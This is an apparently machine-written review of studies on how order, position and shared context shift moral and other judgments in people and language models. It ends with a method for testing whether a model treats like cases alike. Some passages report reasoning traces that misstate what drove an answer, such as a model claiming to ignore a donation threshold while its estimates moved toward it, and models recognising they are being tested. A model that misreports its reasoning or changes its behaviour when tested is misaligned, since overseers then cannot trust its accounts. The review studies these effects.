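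Ethicists have done worse in other studies. According to Horvath, *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, a 2020 paper by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, found that ethicists were no less susceptible than laypeople to order effects in cases like Push. The paper also tested the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that people would judge pushing less harshly if the case offered more alternatives. Adding options did raise ratings of pushing, and experts were no less susceptible to this effect than laypeople.

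Guido Löhr gave the same people different versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about whether to swap real life for a perfectly pleasant simulation. According to Horvath, philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers.

Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a more recent study that followed philosophy students over several years, with a comparison group, to see whether training changes how people judge philosophical cases. The researchers think it plausible that professional philosophers have no special skill at judging them. On their account, philosophers differ from laypeople mainly because they have accepted the standard interpretation of certain cases, often as students and without much deliberation. If that is right, a philosopher may give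 the textbook verdicts on Push and Switch without having worked out a principle that explains both.

New evidence may come soon from another comparison of philosophers with non-philosophers. Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, announced in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for it, but Bauer does not mention order.

### When an expert's verdicts match

In the 2015 experiment, 56% of ethics specialists gave Switch the same rating as Push or Drop when Switch came second, but only 26% did when Switch came first. So no more than 26% of specialists would have given matching ratings in both orders. That is less than half of 56%, so most of the matches when Switch came second probably depended on the order. Matching ratings in that order are therefore weak evidence that a specialist has a settled principle on which the cases are alike.

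The exact share is uncertain because the comparison included only 99 specialists. Among all participants, at most 53% of the matches between Push and Switch in this order would also have occurred in the reverse order. For Drop and Switch, the figure is at most 66%.

Different ratings in the same order are more informative. The other 44% of specialists distinguished the cases even though they had just judged Push or Drop, which usually makes people rate Switch more like that first case. If starting with Push or Drop never has the opposite effect, all of them would also have distinguished the cases with Switch first. On the same assumption, the 26% who gave matching ratings after starting with Switch would have done so in either order.

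## How do language models judge paired cases in separate and shared contexts?

No published study appears to have given the same paired moral cases to the same language models both in separate contexts and in a shared one, though psychologists have often run this comparison on people. Researchers have either tested models on moral cases in a single format or compared formats on tasks without paired moral cases, so their results are only partial evidence about how the format affects a model's moral verdicts.

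In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (September 2026) gave six small open-weight models a Norwegian questionnaire about values such as fairness, loyalty and purity. They presented each item in a fresh context in one condition and several items per prompt in another. Only Gemma 4 E4B gave readable answers to the batched items with both the usual rating scale and a reversed one, and it answered just 27 of 32 items with the usual scale and 19 with the reversed scale. Three Qwen models gave no readable answers to the batches, and two Norwegian NorMistral models gave some with the usual scale only. Andersen and Dichas therefore dropped the comparison between separate and batched items. Larger models could probably answer batched items, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama in Kreutner and colleagues' survey experiment answered 16 questions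 in one prompt.

*Think Before You Lie* (March 2026), a study of dilemmas about honesty, presented each dilemma in isolation. The researchers note that people often judge a bad deed less harshly after a worse one, and acknowledge that they did not test whether a sequence of dilemmas would shift a model's answers.

### Separate queries

Nokhiz and colleagues also used only separate prompts in their August 2026 study, and they note that models may behave differently in a dialogue. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern library funding, a choice between two hospital programmes, and an employee who faces dismissal.

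Each model answered the three versions of each scenario once for each ethical theory, which gave 108 pairs of answers to check for contradictions. The rates that Nokhiz and colleagues report for each model imply the following counts.

| Conflicting pairs of answers | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library funding | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
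| Hospital programmes | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Dismissing an employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The headline figure of 78% comes from the top left cell, which contains only nine pairs. Across the experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted. Nokhiz and colleagues give averages of 25% for deontology, 22% for utilitarianism and 14% for virtue ethics, but the last two are higher than their scenario results imply (19% and 8%).

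The high rate in the dementia case also depends on what counts as a conflict. In one prompt, the question was whether it was morally correct to lie to the mother and so violate a universal duty to be truthful. In another, it was whether it was morally correct to tell her the truth and so put a rule ahead of protecting her. Someone who approves of the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second, so different answers can be consistent.

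Llama answered these two prompts similarly. Both answers described the lie as a compassionate act that might be justified, and both left the final verdict open. Nokhiz and colleagues counted a conflict because one answer made the verdict depend on motives and consequences, while the other made it depend on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. Few readers would call that difference a contradiction. Some of the other conflicts may be due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once.

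*Moral Safety in LLMs* (June 2026) reports a simpler comparison, in which several models judged the same dilemmas in two separate runs, one with a text about the consequences and one without it. Depending on the model, models made the same decision in both runs for 73% to 97% of dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 84 of 100. Some of the changed decisions may have been reasonable, since consequences can matter morally, but models evidently often give the same verdict on two similar cases without seeing them together.

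In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) report running each scenario in its own session so that no case could affect a model's judgment of another. They tested 22 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, GPT and Claude. In one scenario, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Sauter and Schirmer changed scenarios like this one in up to three ways, by making the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with "your family".

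Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. This is unlikely to be chance, because each model answered each version 60 times, across three wordings of the question and both orders of the answer options. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, who each saw only one version of any scenario. People's answers shifted most, by 12 points, when family replaced strangers, while most models' answers shifted most when the benefits were stated explicitly.

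The scenarios about strangers and family are contrast pairs, because many people think we owe more to our families. A model given both versions together might conclude that there is no good reason to treat them differently, or it might treat them differently and cite a special duty to family. The experiment used separate sessions, so it cannot show which of these would happen.

### Two situations in one prompt

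Seeing both situations does not guarantee consistent choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, queried between January and April with reasoning switched off. Each situation, described in a single sentence, violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being.

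Seven principles make 21 possible pairs. Wasson and colleagues built six sets of these pairs, ranging from the most severe violations to the mildest, and showed each pair in both orders. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to answering "1" or "2", so random sampling did not affect the results.

Wasson and colleagues examined whether the models' choices were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, or no ranking of the principles can account for its choices. Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model gave the situation ranked worse a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Only eight sets met a 90% threshold, six of them from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might be using several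 rankings, each of them transitive, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two situations changed either the ranking of the principles or the places where the choices violated transitivity, though the swap should make no difference to which situation is worse. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets. DeepSeek had no change in one set, and the other three models changed in every set.

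Most individual choices may have stayed the same when the situations swapped places, even though 26 of the 30 sets differed. A ranking depends on 21 choices, and a change in any one of them will normally alter the ranking or create a violation. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of changing, about 26 of 30 sets would differ on average.

In some sets, however, swapping the order changed most of the judgments. Grok's two rankings for the fourth set differ on 18 of the 21 pairs. The violation of physical care ranked as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. A model that always chose the situation in the same position would reverse all 21 pairs, so Grok seems to have responded mainly to position in this set.

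Testers often deal with position effects by averaging over both orders, as Sauter and Schirmer did. Averaging can cancel out a preference for one position, but it can also make a model appear to have stable priorities that it does not follow in any particular set of choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

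The labels on the options can matter too. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a June 2025 article on using language models in psychology, reports that Oh and Demberg found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. A tester who puts Switch and Push in one prompt would therefore need to vary both the labels and the order before attributing the choice to the cases themselves.

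These position effects differ from the order effects in the human trolley experiments. People who judged Push first had usually given a verdict on it before they rated Switch. The models in Wasson and colleagues' experiment made a single forced choice after reading both situations, so no earlier verdict could have influenced their answer. This design also did not yield separate verdicts on the two situations.

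It is unclear how well these results apply to models that reason before answering. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on, but they presented cases separately. A model that can compare two cases at length may be less affected by their order.

### Comparisons of formats outside moral cases

The study closest to the missing experiment concerns feelings about money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) compared separate, sequential and joint presentation in GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. The models rated how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the sequential format, each new prompt listed the model's earlier answers, and in the joint format, the model rated all 40 gains and losses in one reply. Each model completed each format 30 times.

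Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ. If ρ is 1, the rating for £10 is ten times the rating for £1, and if ρ is close to 0, the two ratings are almost the same. Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with percentage changes in a stock's price.

| Format | ρ for sums of money | Implied rating of £10 compared with £1 | ρ for stock prices |
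|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times as strong | 0.26–0.43 |
| Sequential | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times as strong | 0.52–0.68 |
| Joint | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times as strong | 0.98–0.99 |

The more sums of money the models had in context, the more closely their ratings followed the size of each sum. When the models rated the sums separately, they rated gains more strongly than equal losses. With all the sums in one prompt, this difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5.

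Joint presentation also required the model to reply with a list of numbers instead of a single rating, which might by itself encourage it to spread its ratings across the scale. The sequential results are better evidence that comparison matters, because the models still gave one rating at a time. But the averages combine very different sequential runs. In some, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the amount, while in others they were nearly flat, perhaps because the early ratings in each run influenced the later ones.

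The pattern fits Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, since a model that sees only £5 has little to compare it with. If models treat lives as they treat pounds, the difference between saving five people and saving a hundred should affect their verdicts more under joint presentation. But trolley verdicts also depend on how the victim dies, and the money experiment has no equivalent. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate whether joint presentation would bring a model's verdicts on Switch and Push closer together.

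In *PRIMEAPE*, a comparison from November, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge 2,205 pairs of other models' answers for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, Phi-4-mini, three Llama models and three Qwen models. They assessed all five criteria in one reply in joint calls and one criterion at a time in separate calls.

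Mikhailov and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), so a judge cannot score well just by giving the most common one. Separate calls lowered the score by 3.0 points on average when judges had to write a rationale before each verdict, but by only 0.2 points when they did not.

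The larger drop may have occurred because the judges wrote more about each criterion in separate calls, not because they lost the shared context. Rationales were 65 words long in separate calls and 33 in joint ones, and asking for them lowered the score in separate calls but raised it in joint ones.

This experiment is only loosely relevant to paired moral cases. Every call included both answers, and the experiment varied only whether the questions about them were asked together or separately. A moral equivalent would be to ask whether pushing the man is wrong and whether it is cruel, in one prompt or in two. Mikhailov and colleagues could also use human preferences as a standard, whereas trolley cases have no agreed correct verdicts.

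Mikhailov and colleagues' test of position is more relevant because it supports Wasson and colleagues' result with a different task. When the two answers swapped places, the judge models kept their verdicts only 64.8% of the time on average, ranging from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Decisions over several turns

Moral decisions can also change when a model makes them repeatedly. In *TPvG* (August 2026), Zhang, Yu and Liu tested eleven older models on a text version of an experiment in which a person can keep money or spend it to reduce electric shocks to somebody else. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Centaur-70B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and 72B, Qwen-Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

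The models kept £0.36 on average when they made a single decision about the situation, and £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. Nine of the eleven kept more in the trial-by-trial version, while Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in either. A longer description of the situation had little effect on the single decision, so extra detail probably does not explain the difference between the two versions.

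The wording of the question might explain the difference between the single and repeated decisions. For the single decision, Zhang and colleagues asked "What would you choose to do?", but in the repeated version they asked how much the model would spend on the current trial. The second question makes the decision a matter of degree and may suggest that spending only part of the money is normal. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 in every trial-by-trial run, which looks more like a fixed response to that question than a gradual change across trials.

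In the most realistic version, the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. The average was £4.86, compared with £7.31 in a similar version without these descriptions. Earlier events in the sequence, or the way the text described them, can therefore influence later decisions. But the models made the same decision repeatedly, so the experiment does not show whether a verdict on one moral case changes the verdict on another.

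Tennant, Henke and colleagues (June 2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test with newer models. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked a model for advice about a moral dilemma. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, with reasoning switched on. The 200 dilemmas came from an existing collection, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face.

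In every conversation, the user gave one reason for an action and one against it. Tennant and colleagues varied which reason came first and whether the user gave both in one message or in two. Another model then rated the final advice on a scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it".

Changing the order of the considerations reversed the advice on whether to take the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the considerations in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24% of cases. These figures probably include some random variation. Tennant and colleagues used settings that reduce randomness but could not afford to repeat the conversations with different random seeds, so they do not report how often the advice changes between identical conversations.

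When the considerations came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the second one, and random variation does not explain the direction of this effect. When both came in the same message, order had no significant effect on the average advice, although it may still have changed individual verdicts in opposite directions.

This result counts against the idea that models simply stick to their first answer. In the longer conversations, the model replied to the first consideration before it read the second. If its main tendency had been to stay consistent with that reply, the first consideration should have had more influence. However, the model may have treated the user's second message as a hint about what the user wanted to hear. In another part of the study, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted their advice slightly towards a view the user had stated, while Claude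 Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

Tennant and colleagues varied the considerations within one dilemma rather than presenting two dilemmas in turn. A second consideration is new evidence about the same action, so the model has a reason to revise its advice. Push gives a model no new facts about Switch. The effect of a later consideration therefore does not show whether a model's verdict on Push would carry over to Switch, as it does in people.

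In both of these studies, the text before the final decision contained the model's earlier answers along with other new material, so the effect of the answers alone can't be determined. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated this effect in 22 open-weight models and found that changing only the first answer shifted the second, though the questions were about topics like whether chess is a sport.

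## Why does a model's first answer change its second?

When a model answers both cases in one context, it computes its second answer from text that includes its first. The first answer can shift the second, though not always towards agreement. In a fresh context, the model has only the second case to work from.

### What the model has to work with

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change between queries. If the context contains only Switch, the model's verdict depends on its weights, the wording of the prompt and random sampling. If the conversation already contains Push and the verdict "wrong", the verdict on Switch also depends on that text. A person may carry over a feeling of horror from Push, but a model can carry over only what comes from the text in its context.

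*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A model agrees to think of a number from 1 to 10 and later, when asked, answers "7". The model's state was identical in every run until that reply, so no run could have contained a hidden choice of 7. The same reasoning applies to a model that gives one-word verdicts and calls pushing wrong in six of ten identical runs. Those six runs differ from the other four only once the verdict is given, and that word can then influence the verdict on Switch. The two verdicts may therefore match in every conversation even though the first was partly a matter of chance.

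In a shared context, a model judges the second case with both the first case and its answer in view. Reading about Push might change a model's verdict on Switch even if the model had not judged Push. To measure the effect of the answer alone, an experimenter has to keep the first case the same and change only the answer.

### Changing a single word

Armstrong did this with 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, 30 of each. Each kind had its own six yes/no questions. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Asking every pair of questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs for chess and 3,600 across all 120 subjects.

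Each conversation began by instructing the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey would. Armstrong then asked the first question, filled in the model's answer as Yes in one version and No in the other, and asked the second question. The two versions differed only in that one word, which was a single token (the unit in which models process text), so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

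Armstrong recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, and converted it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The effect of the first answer, which Armstrong calls coupling, is

coupling = log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a first No.

Suppose the first question is whether it is permissible to push the man, and the second is whether it is permissible to divert the trolley. After a first Yes, the model gives a second Yes a probability of 90%, so the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. After a first No, the probability of a second Yes is 60%, so the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The coupling is the difference, 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. A positive coupling means that a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No. If the two probabilities were swapped,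 the coupling would be −1.79, and a first Yes would make a second Yes less likely.

In this example, the model would probably approve of diverting the trolley whatever it had said about pushing, so even a large coupling need not change the verdict. Log-odds also magnify changes near certainty. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, more than the rise from 60% to 90%. This matters for Armstrong's results because the instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow instructions, gave one answer a probability of at least 99% on about two-thirds of the second questions when those were presented alone. Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

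### A yes-or-no signal inside the model

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list for a first answer of Yes differs from the list for a first answer of No. Armstrong subtracted one list from the other and called the difference the question's commitment direction. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. "Commitment" here doesn't mean that the model feels bound by its answer.

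Two such arrows can point the same way (a cosine similarity of 1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1). The more closely the arrows of two questions aligned, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order, ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. It was lower but still positive (0.27 to 0.68) after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions were in wording and in the model's internal state before it answered, so similar wording does not fully explain the result.

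Armstrong then averaged the arrows to get one direction for all the topics, and reran the conversations while erasing differences along it in a band of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas erasing a random direction left most or all of it. The first answer seems to influence the second mainly through a general yes-or-no signal, not anything specific to chess or lawyers. If the same is true of trolley cases, a first "no" could affect the verdict on Switch even if no reason carries over with it. But the answers in Armstrong's conversations were single words, so they gave no reasons that the model could have carried over.

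The erased direction also affects answers to questions asked alone. Even with a gentler version of the method, two small Qwen3 models changed their answers to at least a third of these questions. A tester therefore can't rely on this method to recover the verdicts a model would have given separately.

### When a first Yes makes a second Yes less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling. Some negative coupling is sensible. For example, calling a tomato a fruit is a reason against also calling it a vegetable. Other pairs, such as whether most lawyers are honest and whether they are trustworthy, should normally get matching answers. The overall percentages combine both kinds of pair, so they do not measure how often a model was incoherent.

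Armstrong also tested three base models, which are trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned. A fixed push along the shared direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 0%, 0% and 21% of questions in the base models, and for 14%, 49% and 43% in their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, the figure was 96%. The sign of the coupling depended mainly on the second question. It is unclear why instruction tuning has this effect.

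The system prompt, the instruction at the start of the conversation, can matter just as much. Armstrong ran six models both with the survey instruction and with a prompt that told the model it was a helpful assistant.

| Share of pairs with positive coupling | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 33% |
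| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 46% |

A tester who used only one system prompt with the first of these models could reach the wrong conclusion about whether its answers tend to agree.

Armstrong asked two questions about one subject, whereas trolley experiments use the same question for two cases. The commitment directions for "Is it permissible?" are probably similar in Switch and Push. If Armstrong's correlation extends to such cases, their coupling should usually be positive, but this is a guess.

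### How far the result extends

Few of Armstrong's questions resemble moral ones, apart from those about social groups, such as whether most politicians are honest. The models gave only one-word answers, and Armstrong turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models that offer it. The largest model had about 73 billion parameters, and none was a closed frontier model.

The order and labels of the options can sway short answers to moral and other questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that order and labels largely determined how 43 older models answered multiple-choice questions from an American census survey. Armstrong avoided letter labels and averaged over both orders of the words "Yes" and "No" in the instructions.

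The survey instruction gives the model no information about the "randomly selected adult" except that this person is taking a survey, so the first answer is evidence about them. Someone who thinks most lawyers are honest probably also thinks they are trustworthy. Some of the coupling may therefore come from the model reasonably inferring what sort of person is answering.

The models also did not choose their first answers. A model that is almost certain chess is a game would hardly ever say No, but half the conversations contained that answer. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models recognise and react to text they generated. A forced answer might therefore influence the second answer differently from one the model chose.

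### Do models defend their own answers?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model sticks to its answer when it considers the same question again. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then gave it advice from an invented second model and let it answer again. Half the time, Gemma's first answer stayed in the conversation, and half the time they replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

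Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the earlier answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but abandoned its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time. So it was not copying blindly, at least on a very easy question. Copying might still matter more when the model is unsure, as it may be about a moral dilemma.

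In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The rate of changed answers then did not differ significantly between trials where the answer was visible (33.2%) and trials where it was hidden (31.3%). They conclude that models have a drive for self-consistency. But a model that had only learned that speakers rarely contradict themselves would behave much the same way.

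*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) also attributes a consistency effect to GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him, after being told to ignore the essay and give its "true attitude". Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued for, and moved further when the researchers had told it that it was free to choose which essay to write. People show the same pattern in experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views.

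Earlier text can also influence a model that has no reason to defend it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), 11 reasoning models did worse on problems in maths, science and coding when the context contained a failed attempt. Their new solutions resembled the failed one, generally even when it was labelled incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes on a long task when their earlier turns contain more mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this.

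A model may also repeat an answer because it would have given that answer anyway. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 wrong answers to trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. The model still got all 81 wrong in a fresh chat, so seeing its first answer was not what kept it wrong. When told the right answer, it corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on how the correction was phrased. Likewise, a model that gives matching verdicts on paired moral cases in one conversation may be giving the verdicts it would have given in separate conversations.

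### Many moral cases in one conversation

Such moral comparisons are rare, but Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) include one in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* as a check on their main experiment. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, cases in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. One set of cases varies whether this patient has stopped the behavior since the diagnosis, and another varies how much the patient knew about the risks. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, which made 19 configurations.

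In the main experiment, each model judged a whole set of cases in one conversation. In the check, every question went into a separate prompt. Models chose to allocate the kidney at random 83% of the time in the shared conversations but 64% of the time in the separate prompts. They also held patients somewhat more responsible for their behaviour in the shared conversations (an average of about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0). Ratings of responsibility for the disease and for losing the kidney changed less, and in opposite directions.

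The higher rate of random allocation may mean that each earlier choice of a lottery made the next one more likely. Or the models may have compared the patients and concluded that a lottery was fair to all of them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the shared conversations contained both earlier cases and earlier answers. Hosseini and colleagues also report averages for each format, not how often a model's verdicts on two particular cases matched.

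### Comparing the cases in a reasoning trace

A model that reasons before it answers can compare the two cases in writing, find no relevant difference and give both the same verdict. This resembles the moral consistency reasoning that Campbell and Kumar describe in people. If the written comparison produces the verdict, the matching answers reflect a judgment about the cases.

Hosseini and colleagues examined 450 explanations of kidney decisions from five model configurations. In 279 of these trials, the model held the patient highly responsible but still chose a lottery, and 97% of those explanations acknowledged this responsibility and appealed to fairness. The models seem to have had a principle, or at least a standard justification, for choosing the lottery.

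Reasoning traces can misdescribe what influenced an answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one example, the cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates falling from 54 million to 36 million, alongside claims that it was ignoring the threshold. A trace may likewise describe two moral cases as alike after the first verdict has already influenced the second.

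Reasoning does not always overturn an early inclination either. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an open-weight model a practical question whose right answer was "drive", and the model chose "walk" in 194 of 210 attempts. Letting it reason at length lowered the error rate by only about five percentage points.

Experimenters can edit a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts an error into the reasoning and lets the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the paper concludes that the written reasoning did not determine the result. With Switch and Push, a tester could replace "there is no relevant difference" with "there is a relevant difference" and see whether the second verdict changes.

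An unchanged verdict would be harder to interpret, because the model might have corrected the edit. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the model explicitly corrected the inserted error in 27% of the altered continuations. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that most models performed much worse after such edits, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered well.

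### Recognising a test of consistency

Two trolley cases in one conversation look like an experiment. A model that recognises this might give matching verdicts because it infers that good answers are consistent, much as a human participant may try to give the answers researchers want.

Older evidence suggests that models can recognise a test from its format. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 saw five questions from a personality questionnaire and identified the type of survey with over 90% accuracy. When a prompt contained more questions, GPT-4 gave more socially desirable answers, for example ones that made it look more agreeable. Telling models that they were taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. A model that sees the cases separately gets fewer clues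 that it is being tested, though even a single trolley case is famous enough to look like a test.

In one set of experiments, newer models rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found such remarks in fewer than 5% of reasoning traces, in every condition, for 11 of 15 models. Those experiments did not involve paired moral cases, and being tested may influence a model even if it doesn't mention the test.

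Recognising a test question also differs from believing that the user is running a test, and the scoring rules in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) treat the two separately. Test awareness would explain matching verdicts only if the model also inferred that the test was about consistency. A trace containing "this is the trolley problem" shows only that the model recognised the question.

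Disguising the pair could make it look less like a test. *Moral Safety in LLMs* uses a similar method to study bias. Some of its prompts state the race and gender of the people in a dilemma, while others make the model work them out by solving a logic puzzle. A tester could move Push to a shipyard and put unrelated questions between it and Switch. If agreement then fell, the model might have been responding earlier to the appearance of a test, or it might now be missing a real similarity between the cases.

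### Learned habits of coherent text

Most people who call an act wrong in one paragraph do not call a very similar act fine in the next. A model trained to predict human writing should therefore assign a higher probability to a second verdict that fits the speaker's first. It can produce such a verdict without comparing the cases or inferring that it is being tested.

Armstrong's base models fit this explanation. They had no instruction tuning, yet 63%, 74% and 93% of their pairs had positive coupling. Kumaran's finding that models stick to an answer only when it appears to be their own also fits, since two different speakers often disagree. However, a general tendency to say Yes after Yes would also produce positive coupling, even between unrelated questions.

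### What would separate these explanations?

Each explanation predicts that the second verdict will respond to a different change in the conversation.

| Possible cause of agreement | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A general yes-or-no signal | Reverse the wording of the second question, so that "no" now expresses the same verdict | The model tends to repeat the word and not the verdict |
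| Consistency with its own answers | Attribute the first answer to another model | Agreement falls |
| Comparison in the reasoning | Edit the conclusion of the comparison | The second verdict follows the edit |
| Recognition of a consistency test | Say that the test is about something else | Agreement falls, though the cases are just as easy to compare |
| Habits of coherent text | Use a base model and have either one character or two give the verdicts | Agreement is higher with one character |

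Several of these causes could act together. For example, a model might lean towards "wrong" because it has just called pushing wrong, and then write a comparison that justifies this. If the model relied on the comparison, editing it would change the verdict, even though the first answer had shaped the comparison. To detect the first answer's influence, the tester would also have to change that answer and let the model write its reasoning again.

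## How can a test tell copied agreement from like treatment?

A model that copies its first answer will have a high agreement rate within one conversation, so a high rate does not show that a model treats like cases alike. To tell copying from like treatment, a tester has to get the model's verdict on each case in a fresh context, then see how those verdicts change when another case and a verdict on it come first.

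### How often should separate verdicts match?

Suppose that in fresh contexts a model calls the action in case A permissible with probability *a*, and the action in case B permissible with probability *b*. Neither answer can influence the other, so the two verdicts match with probability

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The first term is the chance that both verdicts are "permissible", and the second is the chance that both are "impermissible". If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the agreement rate is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. The model treats the two cases alike, yet 42% of the pairs conflict, the same rate as if the tester had asked about case A twice.

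A fair test therefore compares the model's agreement across the two cases with its agreement with itself on repeated runs of the same case. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, two runs of case A match 82% of the time and two runs of case B match 58% of the time, which averages 70%. A run of A and a run of B match only 34% of the time. The shortfall of 36 percentage points always equals (*a* − *b*)², here 0.6 squared, so in fresh contexts the agreement rate provides no information beyond *a* and *b*. Comparing *a* with *b* directly is simpler.

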